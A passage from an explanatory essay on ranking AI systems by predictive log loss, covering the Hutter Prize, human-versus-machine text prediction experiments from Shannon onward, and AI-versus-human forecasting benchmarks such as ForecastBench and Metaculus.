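But the prize measures something quite far from what the engineer wants to know. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, grants that the scoring rule is sound in theory but argues that it excludes the kind of system that now leads AI. By this score, Gwern writes, a model like GPT-5 comes out "stupider than a cat". Large language models get their ability from enormous numbers of parameters, and the prize counts the size of those parameters like that of any other part of the decompressor. Gwern calculates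 that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, which saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text, would have to compress about 800 terabytes before the savings made up for its extra size, whereas the contest text is one gigabyte.

The hardware limits also put large models at a disadvantage. Gwern gives these as roughly one processor core and 100 gigabytes of disk, on top of the memory limit. Mahoney also runs a benchmark on the same text with looser limits, on which a small neural network with 56 million parameters, trained on one graphics processor, beat a leading conventional compressor.

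Gwern also complains that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research. But at least one paper, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), names the prize as its original inspiration. It uses a neural network as a compressor to solve visual puzzles.

The complaint about size is right if the aim is to rank the systems people use, but it matters less if the aim is to measure learning. A program that starts with almost nothing and has to find the regularities in one gigabyte of text shows something close to the capacity to learn, which Wang separates from skill, while a large model already trained on most of the internet shows skill. The prize and a plain log loss test could therefore rank two systems differently without either ranking being wrong.

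Gwern proposes to replace the penalty for size with a test on future Wikipedia edits. Entrants would train their systems on today's Wikipedia and submit them, and the organisers would score them on the edits people make over the following month or year, with the same amount of computing power for everyone. Nobody could copy the answers, since they wouldn't exist yet. A good predictor would need some idea of which facts will go out of date.

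The proposal would also show every entrant the current champion's predictions and give credit only for improving on them. This rule would suit her less. It is a sensible way to reward new discoveries, but a weak system that corrects one of the champion's habits could outscore a strong system that makes the same errors as the champion.

### Whether lower loss goes with greater ability

The proofs cover only ideal predictors, so ranking real systems by log loss needs support from experiments. The best-known study is by Huang and colleagues, from 2024. They took 31 public language models, made by different organisations and with up to 72 billion parameters, and measured their bits per character on collections of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, each with roughly 100 million characters or more. They didn't count a model's size in its score, and they used recent text to reduce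 the chance that the models had memorised it. They compared the losses with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and benchmark score was about −0.95 (negative because a lower loss is better), so a straight line accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores. That is impressive for models that differed in size, design and training data. The remaining 10 per cent still matters when comparing two systems with similar losses.

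In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested several newer coding models on the coding part of that comparison, three benchmarks of short Python problems, and found no clear correlation between the models' losses and their scores. They thought the benchmarks were more likely to be at fault than the losses. Some models had seen similar exercises in training, and others wrote reasonable programs in a format that the marking software couldn't read.

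They therefore built a broader set of tests, covering several programming languages as well as explaining and repairing code. They also gave every model a short round of extra training on how to format its answers. One small model gave 136 empty answers to a set of programming problems before this training and one afterwards. They measured the losses on code from GitHub projects created after the models' training data ended, and excluded any code written by a model, since it might favour models related to the one that wrote it.

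With these changes the correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. Each equal drop in loss multiplied the score by about the same factor, rather than adding about the same amount as Huang and colleagues had found. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They chose the logarithm after trying both fits, so the exact shape is less certain. The shape hardly matters for ranking, because under either fit the system with the lower loss should score higher. It matters more that the relationship vanished on the old benchmarks and came back only after extra training. The engineer can't retrain the systems she is comparing, so she may find that the better predictor does worse at the job because of something as mundane as formatting.

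*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers the objection that a program which makes .zip files compresses text without understanding any of it. It replies that compression always reflects sensitivity to some kind of structure, but that the amount of compression doesn't show which kind. This is another problem with using total log loss, which counts every symbol equally, even though very few of the symbols in a metallurgy report depend on metallurgy. On the word "cracked", A gained 1.17 bits over B. If the report is 2,000 characters long and B predicts spelling and layout better by just 0.001 bits per character, B gains 2 bits and wins overall.

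The engineer could score only the words that report results. She would need to know enough to pick out those words, but she wouldn't need to know which results were right. Huang and colleagues addressed the same difficulty more coarsely, by matching each collection of text to the ability they wanted to measure.

Both studies left out assistant models, the kind of system most people use. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which are trained to predict raw text but not to act as assistants. Training a model to answer questions may worsen its loss on a web page while making it more useful, because the model is no longer being trained to predict arbitrary text. Loss also does not measure what a model could do with a search engine or a calculator.

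*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes a score for whole systems, including their tools. The score counts the bits of extra help a system needs to reconstruct a result that an observer will accept. But the observer has to decide which reconstructions are acceptable, whereas plain text prediction only requires checking whether the reconstruction matches the text.

Even the strongest correlations come from benchmarks with answer keys, so they show that log loss agrees with a knowledgeable judge when one is available. Concluding that log loss would still track ability among systems that know more than any judge requires extrapolating far beyond the models in these studies.

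In June 2005, Mahoney asked Bowery how anyone would know that computers had become smarter than people. Bowery guessed that computers would then compress text better than people with comparable knowledge, but said he didn't know how well people can compress text.

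## Humans and machines compared at predicting text

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), more than fifty years before Bowery's reply, Claude Shannon estimated how well a person can predict text. Shannon, who founded information theory, wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the average log loss of the best possible predictor. Nobody has that predictor, so he used a person instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks English knows an enormous amount about which letters tend to follow which.

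### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon reduced the text to 27 characters, the 26 letters and the space. The subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage in turn, trying until she got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one run of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), his only subject was his wife.

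In his main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the subject had seen. When she had seen about 100 characters, she guessed 80 of the 100 test characters on the first try and 7 on the second.

These counts show how she ranked the characters but not how sure she was, so they yield only bounds. Suppose an alphabet has two letters and a person's first guess is right 80 per cent of the time. Two different people could produce this record. One is 80 per cent sure every time, and her average log loss is 0.72 bits. The other is certain of 60 per cent of the letters and has no idea about the other 40 per cent, where half her guesses are right by luck. Her average loss is only 0.40 bits, because she loses nothing on the letters she is certain of and one bit on each of the others.

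Shannon's formulas cover any alphabet. If q_i is the share of characters that the subject finds on the ith guess, the entropy lies between

Σ i (q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i and −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

For the two-letter alphabet, these give the same 0.40 and 0.72. With no preceding text, Shannon used known letter frequencies instead of his subject's guesses and got bounds of 3.2 and 4.0 bits per character. Her guesses with 100 characters of preceding text gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3. The upper bound holds no matter how badly the subject guesses. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, and used rough calculations to argue that it also holds for a human.

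The figure of 1.3, which became famous as the human score, is actually the score of a program that uses the subject's rankings and always gives her first choice a probability of 80 per cent, her second choice 7 per cent, and so on. If her confidence matched her success rate, her own predictions would have scored at least as well. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later used simulated guessing games to narrow the range, and put the entropy of English below about 1.1 bits per character, a score no language model had reached at the time.

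### Betting on the next letter

More guesses wouldn't have solved the problem. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that except in degenerate cases neither bound settles on the true entropy, however long the game goes on. They had their subjects bet instead. A subject divides all her money among the 27 characters, loses whatever she put on the wrong ones and gets back 27 times what she put on the right one. If she bets in proportion to her probabilities, her winnings reveal her log loss. For a subject who starts with one dollar and has S dollars after n characters, it is

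log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n bits per character.

Someone who spreads her money evenly over the 27 possible characters never gains or loses any, and her prediction loss is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, per character. Someone who averages 1.3 bits per character over 75 characters turns one dollar into about 10^78 dollars, so the bets had to use imaginary money.

Ren and colleagues report that twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography, with losses ranging from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. The subjects each spent about five hours, or four minutes per character. Pooling their bets gave a loss of 1.25. Two other subjects bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and had losses of 1.26 and 1.30.

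The usual objection to this betting method is that people overrate rare events, as they do when they buy lottery tickets. Suppose a subject should be 98 per cent sure of the next letter but bets only 85 per cent of her money on it. If we treat all the other letters as one outcome, her average log loss doubles from 0.14 to 0.28 bits. Many letters in English text are nearly certain, so these extra losses would add up. The betting results may therefore understate how well people could predict text from what they know, although misjudging its own confidence does make a predictor worse by log loss.

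Ren and colleagues ran Shannon's game on a far larger scale. They recruited 683 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tried betting, but most people gave up before finishing. All the prediction sessions together gave an upper bound of about 1.4 bits per character, and the best 1,000 sessions gave 1.22.

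The lower figure may overstate how well people predict text. Choosing the sessions with the fewest guesses per character favours easy sentences and luck as well as skill, and participants could have looked the sentences up online. Ren and colleagues also extended a fitted curve to estimate the result with unlimited context. But theirs is the only one of these experiments with enough data to show how unreliable the small ones were, including Shannon's, which based its estimate of 1.3 on 100 characters. When Ren and colleagues drew random batches of 100 sessions, 90 per cent of the estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47, and the average was too low because small samples miss rare characters.

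### The compression record against the human figure

In the mid-1990s, people still seemed much better than machines at predicting text. Kontoyiannis asked what made humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. Teahan and Cleary (1996) compressed text to 1.46 bits per character, but they doubted that purely character-based models would improve dramatically, because human readers can use meaning, which the computer models of the day could not.

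The Hutter Prize page shows what happened next. The sizes below include the decompressor.

| Date of entry | File | Total size in bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 (baseline) | 100 megabytes | 18,324,887 | 1.47 |
| September 2006 | 100 megabytes | 17,073,018 | 1.37 |
| May 2007 | 100 megabytes | 16,481,655 | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | 100 megabytes | 15,949,688 | 1.28 |
| November 2017 | 100 megabytes | 15,284,944 | 1.22 |
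| July 2019 (baseline) | 1 gigabyte | 116,673,681 | 0.93 |
| September 2024 | 1 gigabyte | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |

In July 2007 Baldrson wrote on the technology site Slashdot, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, that the May entry, at 1.319 bits per character, had come within 1 per cent of the threshold for artificial intelligence. The threshold was the top of Shannon's range, 1.3 bits per character, so the entry was actually 1.5 per cent above it. The next winning program, which was still only a compressor, crossed the threshold in 2009.

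The comparison was doubtful from the start because the two texts are so different. Shannon's subject read literary prose written in an alphabet of 27 characters. *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) describes the prize file as the beginning of a dump of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. The file has capitals, punctuation and digits, which give a predictor more to get wrong. It also has XML tags that mark where each article and title begins and ends, and these are so repetitive that a good compressor can encode them in very few bits. One Slashdot reader noted at the time that a program could gain a lot just from understanding the structure of the file.

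Later results suggest that the markup matters more. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2018) tested neural networks that keep adjusting themselves as they read. They reached 1.08 bits per character on the prize's unaltered text but did worse, at 1.19, on text8, a version of Wikipedia that contains just Shannon's 27 characters. If the 2007 compressor's score had worsened in the same proportion, it would have been about 1.45 on the plain text, missing the supposed threshold by a wide margin.

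Other differences favoured the human. Shannon's subject already knew English, whereas a prize entry has to learn most of it from the file, and every byte of its program counts against its score. But the compressor could use everything earlier in the file, while she had only 100 characters. Shannon also noted that scores tend to be poorer on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary English, so there is no single human score to compare machines with.

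In spring 2026, the listed record for the one-gigabyte file was 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll with a program called fx2-cmix. Multiplying by eight and dividing by a billion gives 0.886 bits per character. *cmix-obias*, a submission from August 2026, builds on the same program, so the record may have been broken since. Without the prize's limits on time and memory, the best total in the *Large Text Compression Benchmark* is 107,261,318 bytes, or 0.858 bits per character, by a program called nncp.

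These numbers are far below 1.3, but most of the fall since 2017 comes from the switch to a longer file. Another program on the benchmark, cmix, compresses the first 100 megabytes to 1.17 bits per character and the whole gigabyte to 0.86. A longer file gives a program more text to learn from, and the later text may also be easier to predict. In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries have also become overfitted to this particular file, and asks whether such programs are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting.

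### Machines on plainer and newer text

Results on text8 make a better comparison, because text8 uses the same alphabet as the human experiments. Ren and colleagues cite a text8 score of 1.08 bits per character for Transformer-XL, a neural network from 2019, and report 1.22 for their best human sessions. They conclude that people may not be able to beat computers at guessing characters. However, the people and the network still had different texts and different amounts of context. The network's log loss is also exact, whereas the human figure is an upper bound.

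A network that used the same method of continuous adjustment as Krause and colleagues was tested on the same 75 characters as the people in Cover and King's first experiment. Like them, it could learn from the whole of the book up to that point. It lost 1.31 bits per character, against 1.29 for the best of the twelve people and 1.59 for the average one. The gap between the network and the best person is only 1.5 bits over all 75 characters, so luck on a single letter could have reversed it. The network therefore tied with the best person and did fairly clearly better than the average one.

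A machine might also do well on old text because it has memorised the text. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) tested a compressor built around a language model on a document published after the model's training data ended. The compressor needed 0.723 bits per byte. Memorisation can't explain this result, but it covers only one document, and no person has a score on it.

### People against language models, one token at a time

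*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares people and language models on the task developers train the models to do. It reports two experiments using passages from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

The first experiment measured how often a predictor's top choice is right. Sixty people, drawn from the staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and from a Facebook group, played a game in which they guessed each token of a text and then saw the answer. They were paid 30 dollars an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total, of which 29 per cent were right. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, was also more accurate than all sixty people.

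The second experiment estimated perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means a predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. People can't write down probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the researchers asked them to compare two at a time, the token that really came next and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants chose one of eleven confidence levels, from 1 to 99 per cent.

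Comparisons between tokens are enough to recover the probability a person gives each one. If someone thinks "red" is twice as likely as "pink" and four times as likely as "white", and these are the only options, she gives "red" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 0.57. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers sampled rival tokens from GPT-2 small and weighted the answers to correct for the sampling. A participant who believed that GPT-2 wrote exactly like a person would have no reason to prefer either token, and would answer 50 per cent every time. To prevent this, the researchers designed the scoring so that the best strategy was to report how likely each token seemed in its own right.

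Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons and did worse than GPT-2 small. The method understates everyone's loss, by up to about half a bit in the researchers' checks, but the gaps between people and language models were much larger.

This seems odd, because people write far more coherently than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor must assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, down to details no reader would care about. Knowing many names and facts also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) calls this a possible confounder, since language models may store more general knowledge than people. That may well be why the models predict text better than people do.

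### Whether the people had a fair chance

An obvious objection is that the participants were untrained, hurried and doing an unnatural task. People don't normally think in tokens, which can be fragments of words, or express their uncertainty about them in percentages. The comparison game's 120 rounds took about 30 minutes, or 15 seconds each, whereas Cover and King's subjects spent four minutes on a single character.

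Seven people in a study by Shlegeris and colleagues practised for roughly five hours, guessing more than 500 tokens each, but their accuracy was still between 26 and 32 per cent. The researchers think some people might beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

The researchers' answer on tokens is weaker. When they kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62 per cent of the total, the gap in accuracy between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because fragments had confused people or because the filter removed rare names, which models predict better than people do. The website also couldn't accept some invisible tokens, such as line breaks, but the researchers left those out of the results.

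The researchers concede that their probability experiment has considerable limitations. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, and people who are bad at stating their confidence will look like bad predictors regardless of how well they know English. The researchers put the language models through the same procedure and rounded the models' answers to the same eleven levels, but that can't correct for a person's confusion about the rules. The accuracy experiment is more convincing because participants didn't have to give percentages.

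Shlegeris and colleagues cite an independent experiment with a similar result. In that 2022 study by Goldstein and others, GPT-2's guesses about a podcast transcript were right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the combined guesses of 50 people.

Shlegeris and colleagues also rightly reject a widely repeated claim that humans have a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. The human figure came from an experiment in which people rated how human various sentences looked but did not predict any text. The experimenters fitted a curve to the ratings for text from some weak language models, then extended it far beyond the data to the point where real human text would lie.

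### How firmly the claim stands

Machines almost certainly predict text better than ordinary readers do on ordinary web pages. Tiredness or a clumsy website could not explain a gap as wide as the one between people's 29 per cent and GPT-3's 56 per cent, and GPT-3 is now an old model.

The conclusion that machines predict text better than people is less secure for the best human predictors working slowly. Cover and King's best subject matched a neural network of the late 2010s, and the twelve subjects together did slightly better than it. Machines have improved a lot since, so a current model would probably beat them. Testing one on the same passage would prove little, though, because its training data may well include the book. A fair comparison would need new text, the same context for both sides, and people with the patience to place hundreds of careful bets.

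The participants in these experiments read general prose outside their specialities. A metallurgist predicting a colleague's report on an alloy might score much higher than 29 per cent, and perhaps higher than a model that knows less metallurgy. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that one can construct passages on which people beat any language model. So machines predict typical English better than nearly everybody, but these experiments don't show that machines beat every expert on every text.

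## What the prediction test can rank once machines predict better than humans

Machines now predict ordinary English better than nearly everybody. The prediction test can still rank them if the test-maker scores their predictions against the text that a person went on to write, though small differences take a lot of text to detect. If she uses people's predictions as the right answers instead, the test can't rank systems above human level.

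### When people's predictions are the ground truth

Suppose a panel of readers estimates how likely each symbol is to come next, and a program draws symbols with those probabilities and scores systems on how well they predict them. At one point in the text, the panel gives 1 a 70 per cent chance, but writers put a 1 there 90 per cent of the time. System A gives 1 the true probability of 90 per cent, and System B gives it the panel's 70 per cent.

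| Ground truth | A's average log loss | B's average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| What the panel expects | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| What writers write | 0.47 | 0.64 |

System A predicts writers better, but system B wins if the panel's judgments decide the score. No system can beat a perfect copy of the panel, because any departure from the panel's probabilities raises the average loss, whether the system departs out of ignorance or because it noticed something the panel missed.

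The panel can still rank systems that know less than it does, because those systems lose points mainly through ignorance. If both systems know more than the panel, the one that stays closer to the panel's view wins, and it may well be the weaker one. Asking the panel to name a single symbol doesn't help, because a system would then do best by predicting the panel's favourite.

### When the written text is the ground truth

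Let P(x) be the probability that the writer's next symbol is x, given the text so far, and let Q(x) be the probability a predictor gives it. The predictor's log loss on x is log₂ 1/Q(x), so its expected loss is

Σ P(x) log₂ 1/Q(x) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)/Q(x).

The right-hand side only splits the logarithm in two. The first sum is the entropy of the source at that point, which is the same for every predictor. The second is the predictor's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source, which is zero if the predictor's probabilities match the source's and positive otherwise. In the example above, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A's divergence is zero and B's is 0.17 bits, so B's loss is 0.64 bits.

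Human ability doesn't appear in this formula. A person predicting the text has a divergence like any other predictor, and the formula applies in the same way when a machine's divergence drops below hers.

The tester also doesn't need to know the entropy. When she subtracts one system's expected loss from the other's, the entropy cancels, leaving only the difference between their divergences. This helps because, as Mahoney points out, the entropy of real text can't be computed directly.

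A tester would need to know the entropy of the text to tell how much the systems could still improve. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with a standard cipher under the key "foobar". A short program can print the result, but it looks random to anyone without the key. Two systems that lacked the key would both have a loss of about eight bits per byte, and a tester who saw them tie might wrongly conclude that nobody could do better. Similarly, if two strong predictors of English tie, they may both be close to the entropy, or they may both be missing the same patterns.

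### How much text a small difference takes

Suppose A's average loss is really 0.01 bits per symbol lower than B's. On any single symbol the difference between their losses will usually be much larger than that, in one direction or the other. If it has a standard deviation of 1 bit and the symbols are independent, the average over n symbols has a standard error of 1/√n bits. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the tester needs

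2/√n = 0.01, so n = 200² = 40,000.

If the symbols are characters, that is only about 7,000 words, but a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much text. The engineer's metallurgy reports are about 2,000 characters long, so she could detect a gap of 0.01 bits with 20 reports, while a gap of 0.001 bits would take 2,000 reports that neither system had seen.

These figures are a bit optimistic. If the true gap is two standard errors, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time. To be about 98 per cent sure of measuring a gap of at least two standard errors, she would need 160,000 symbols. Neighbouring symbols also aren't independent, because a system that recognises the subject of a paragraph predicts many of its words better. But two systems that both get close to the writer's probabilities also get close to each other, so the standard deviation falls. If it fell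 to 0.2 bits, a gap of 0.01 bits would equal two standard errors after only 1,600 symbols.

### Log loss among current models

Some developers already want to compare their best models this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes log-perplexity as a shared measure, meaning the average log loss per token on text that the developer kept out of the training data. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

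He lists the unknown entropy among the measure's drawbacks. As models approach the entropy, the score will improve more slowly, but he expects each small gain to correspond to a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the formula, which gives only the amount of loss remaining, not the abilities a model would gain by removing it.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a comparison much like the one the engineer wants to make, in which nobody had to judge any answers. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. Microsoft says this is close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

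However, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same log-perplexity, though GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later. Zvi thinks OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from work done after the initial training on text, including teaching models to reason before they answer. Pachocki accepts that such reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. So two systems can have the same log loss even when one is far more capable in use. Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

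### Knowing the truth and predicting the mistake

When writers are wrong, the correct answer is a poor prediction of what they will write. Suppose a magazine asks its readers whether aluminium turns brittle in the cold, as many steels do. It doesn't, but 70 per cent of the readers who reply say it does. Three systems predict what the next reader will write.

- A knows that aluminium stays tough and that most readers think otherwise. It gives "brittle" a probability of 0.7 and "tough" 0.3.
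- B believes that aluminium turns brittle and expects some readers to disagree. It also gives "brittle" 0.7 and "tough" 0.3.
- C knows that aluminium stays tough and assumes readers know it too. It gives "tough" 0.9 and "brittle" 0.1.

A and B both lose 0.88 bits on average, and C loses 2.37. This correctly ranks C as the worst at predicting readers, but it is useless for ranking the systems as metallurgists, because B is wrong about the metal and still ties with A and places above C.

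More text might separate A from B. If somebody cools a bar of aluminium, hits it and writes down what happened, A will predict that the bar bent and B will predict that it snapped. So the test can detect A's better knowledge in text whose author has checked what happens. But if everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, and no observation ever corrects them, the test can't detect that A knows better, however much of their writing it uses.

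### Whether predicting people is harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what a person writes can take much more intelligence than writing it. He therefore rejects the conclusion these examples may suggest, that a system trained to predict people will only learn to be like them.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. A predictor with unlimited computing power would lose at most one bit on the primes, for not knowing which comes first. If the primes have hundreds of digits, any system that can't factor the product will lose hundreds of bits. Yudkowsky makes the same point with hashes, which are short codes that anyone can compute from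 a text but that are practically impossible to turn back into the text. A writer can easily print a hash followed by its text, but a predictor has to reverse the hash to predict the text.

Most writing isn't like this, but his other examples are more ordinary. The results section of a scientific paper depends on an experiment, and a news report depends on what happened that day, which perhaps no human could have foreseen. An author may spend hours on a passage that a language model has to predict in a fixed number of steps. People also make errors, and predicting which error someone will make takes more than being just as likely to make it.

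Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that knows this person so well that it gives the next word, "mongo", a probability of 20 per cent and so loses 2.3 bits on it. A system that could only guess among a million equally likely inventions would lose about 20 bits. He concludes that a system that can play a person convincingly may be more intelligent than that person, and that the training task is harder than being a human.

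Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* think the last step goes too far. One reviewer says the essay supports the claim that human ability isn't enough to predict all text perfectly, but then states a bolder one, that the task is harder than being a human. The reviewer objects that being a human has no ceiling at human level either, since more intelligent people do better at it. The reviewer also thinks the title confuses the task with the system, because training a model on prediction doesn't determine what sort of thing it becomes. (In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* made the related point that people predict their next sensations on the same level at which an AI predicts tokens.) Another critic accepts the conclusion but calls the argument for it invalid. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky meant only that the training task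 keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

The critics accept this, and it is all a tester needs. Her ranking depends on whether the two systems differ in how well they predict the harder parts of the text, however the dispute over whether the task is "harder than being a human" is settled. If neither system can crack a hash, both lose the same number of bits on it, so the hash doesn't affect the ranking. If one of them predicts "mongo", she learns that it knows a lot about one person.

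The reviewer also noted that the question had lost much of its practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. A tester can still rank these models by how well they predict human text, but the change in training may explain some of the gap between log loss and usefulness in OpenAI's figures.

### Letting events decide

Yudkowsky's example of news reports suggests a way to keep writers' mistakes from affecting the test. If the engineer cares about what happens rather than what people write, she can ask both systems for the probability that the bar will crack, then cool the bar and see whether it cracks.

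The test on future Wikipedia edits in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* is a halfway step. Many of those edits follow events, such as elections and deaths, but the score still depends on how editors record them. The essay also suggests filtering out vandalism and obvious edit wars, and somebody would have to decide what counts as either.

Forecasting tournaments mostly do without the writer. Organisers ask questions such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing before a certain date, entrants give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. Many use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If A gives the bar a 0.9 probability of cracking, B gives it 0.4, and it cracks, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.36.

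The limit has the same form as before. If an event has a probability p and a system always says q, its average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is the same for every predictor and takes the place of entropy. The second takes the place of divergence and, again, does not depend on human ability.

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, says developers can't train on the answers to its FutureEval benchmark, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, because the answers don't exist yet. It also says scores won't reach a ceiling because the questions can get harder. The first claim is sound, but the second holds only for questions that more knowledge would help to answer. Every sensible forecaster gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, so a question about a coin toss can't separate them.

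### ForecastBench

The best-known automated version is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, a program collects new questions and outcomes every night, taking some questions from prediction markets and generating others from databases of share prices and similar data. The people running the test don't have to know more than the forecasters.

For a long time, people forecast better than models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably had. The leading system came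 from Cassi AI. When the institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it got a p-value of 0.41, which is much too high to rule out equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the standings on market questions as of 11 August. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on an index where always answering 50 per cent would earn about 50 and perfect foresight would earn 100.

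The human data in this comparison are weak. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on one day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have outcomes so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that they and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. With this adjustment, according to Dominus, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the whole pool of questions had become harder, although their forecasts hadn't changed. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, adds that the questions with known outcomes tend to have short time horizons. The engineer could avoid most of these problems by giving her two systems the same questions on the same day.

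Dominus found a more serious difficulty. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, which is roughly the probability that bettors assign to the outcome. An entrant that just repeated this price would score 70.93. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons.

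So an entry may get a good score on market questions mostly by relying on the human judgement reflected in the market price. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, since an entry that improves on the price has added something of its own. But a tester who wants to know what the systems can work out for themselves should either hide the price or, as Gwern suggests for text, give credit only for improving on it.

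### Tournaments between people and machines

Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly, by having both forecast the same questions without letting the AI systems see the human answers. In the tournament that began in January 2026, a team of AI systems scored −1.25 against a team of ten professional forecasters, where zero means equal, according to Metaculus. In the previous such comparison, in spring 2025, the AI team scored −20.03.

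The teams shared only 99 questions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If the true gap is 1.25 points and the scores stay as variable as they were, detecting it would take about 830 questions. A single report contains thousands of symbols to predict, but questions about the world accumulate slowly and can't be scored until their answers are known. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system, though Metaculus warns that luck plays a larger part when so many individuals are compared.

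On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Among hundreds of entrants, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

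The test ranked AI systems above the best human entrant without anyone more capable marking the answers, which is good evidence that it still works after machines catch up with people. It also scored whole systems, including their searches and reasoning, which a base model's log loss does not measure.

It is weaker evidence about who forecasts best. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and four months is a short horizon. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published a month before the result, described such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen. Nobody knows how much further forecasters can improve. The Hindustan Times compares the problem to weather forecasts, which become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic.

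Events can't settle some forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. One such question is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. If the Democrats lose, no event will show what would have happened had they won, and even if they win, a crash won't show that their victory caused it.

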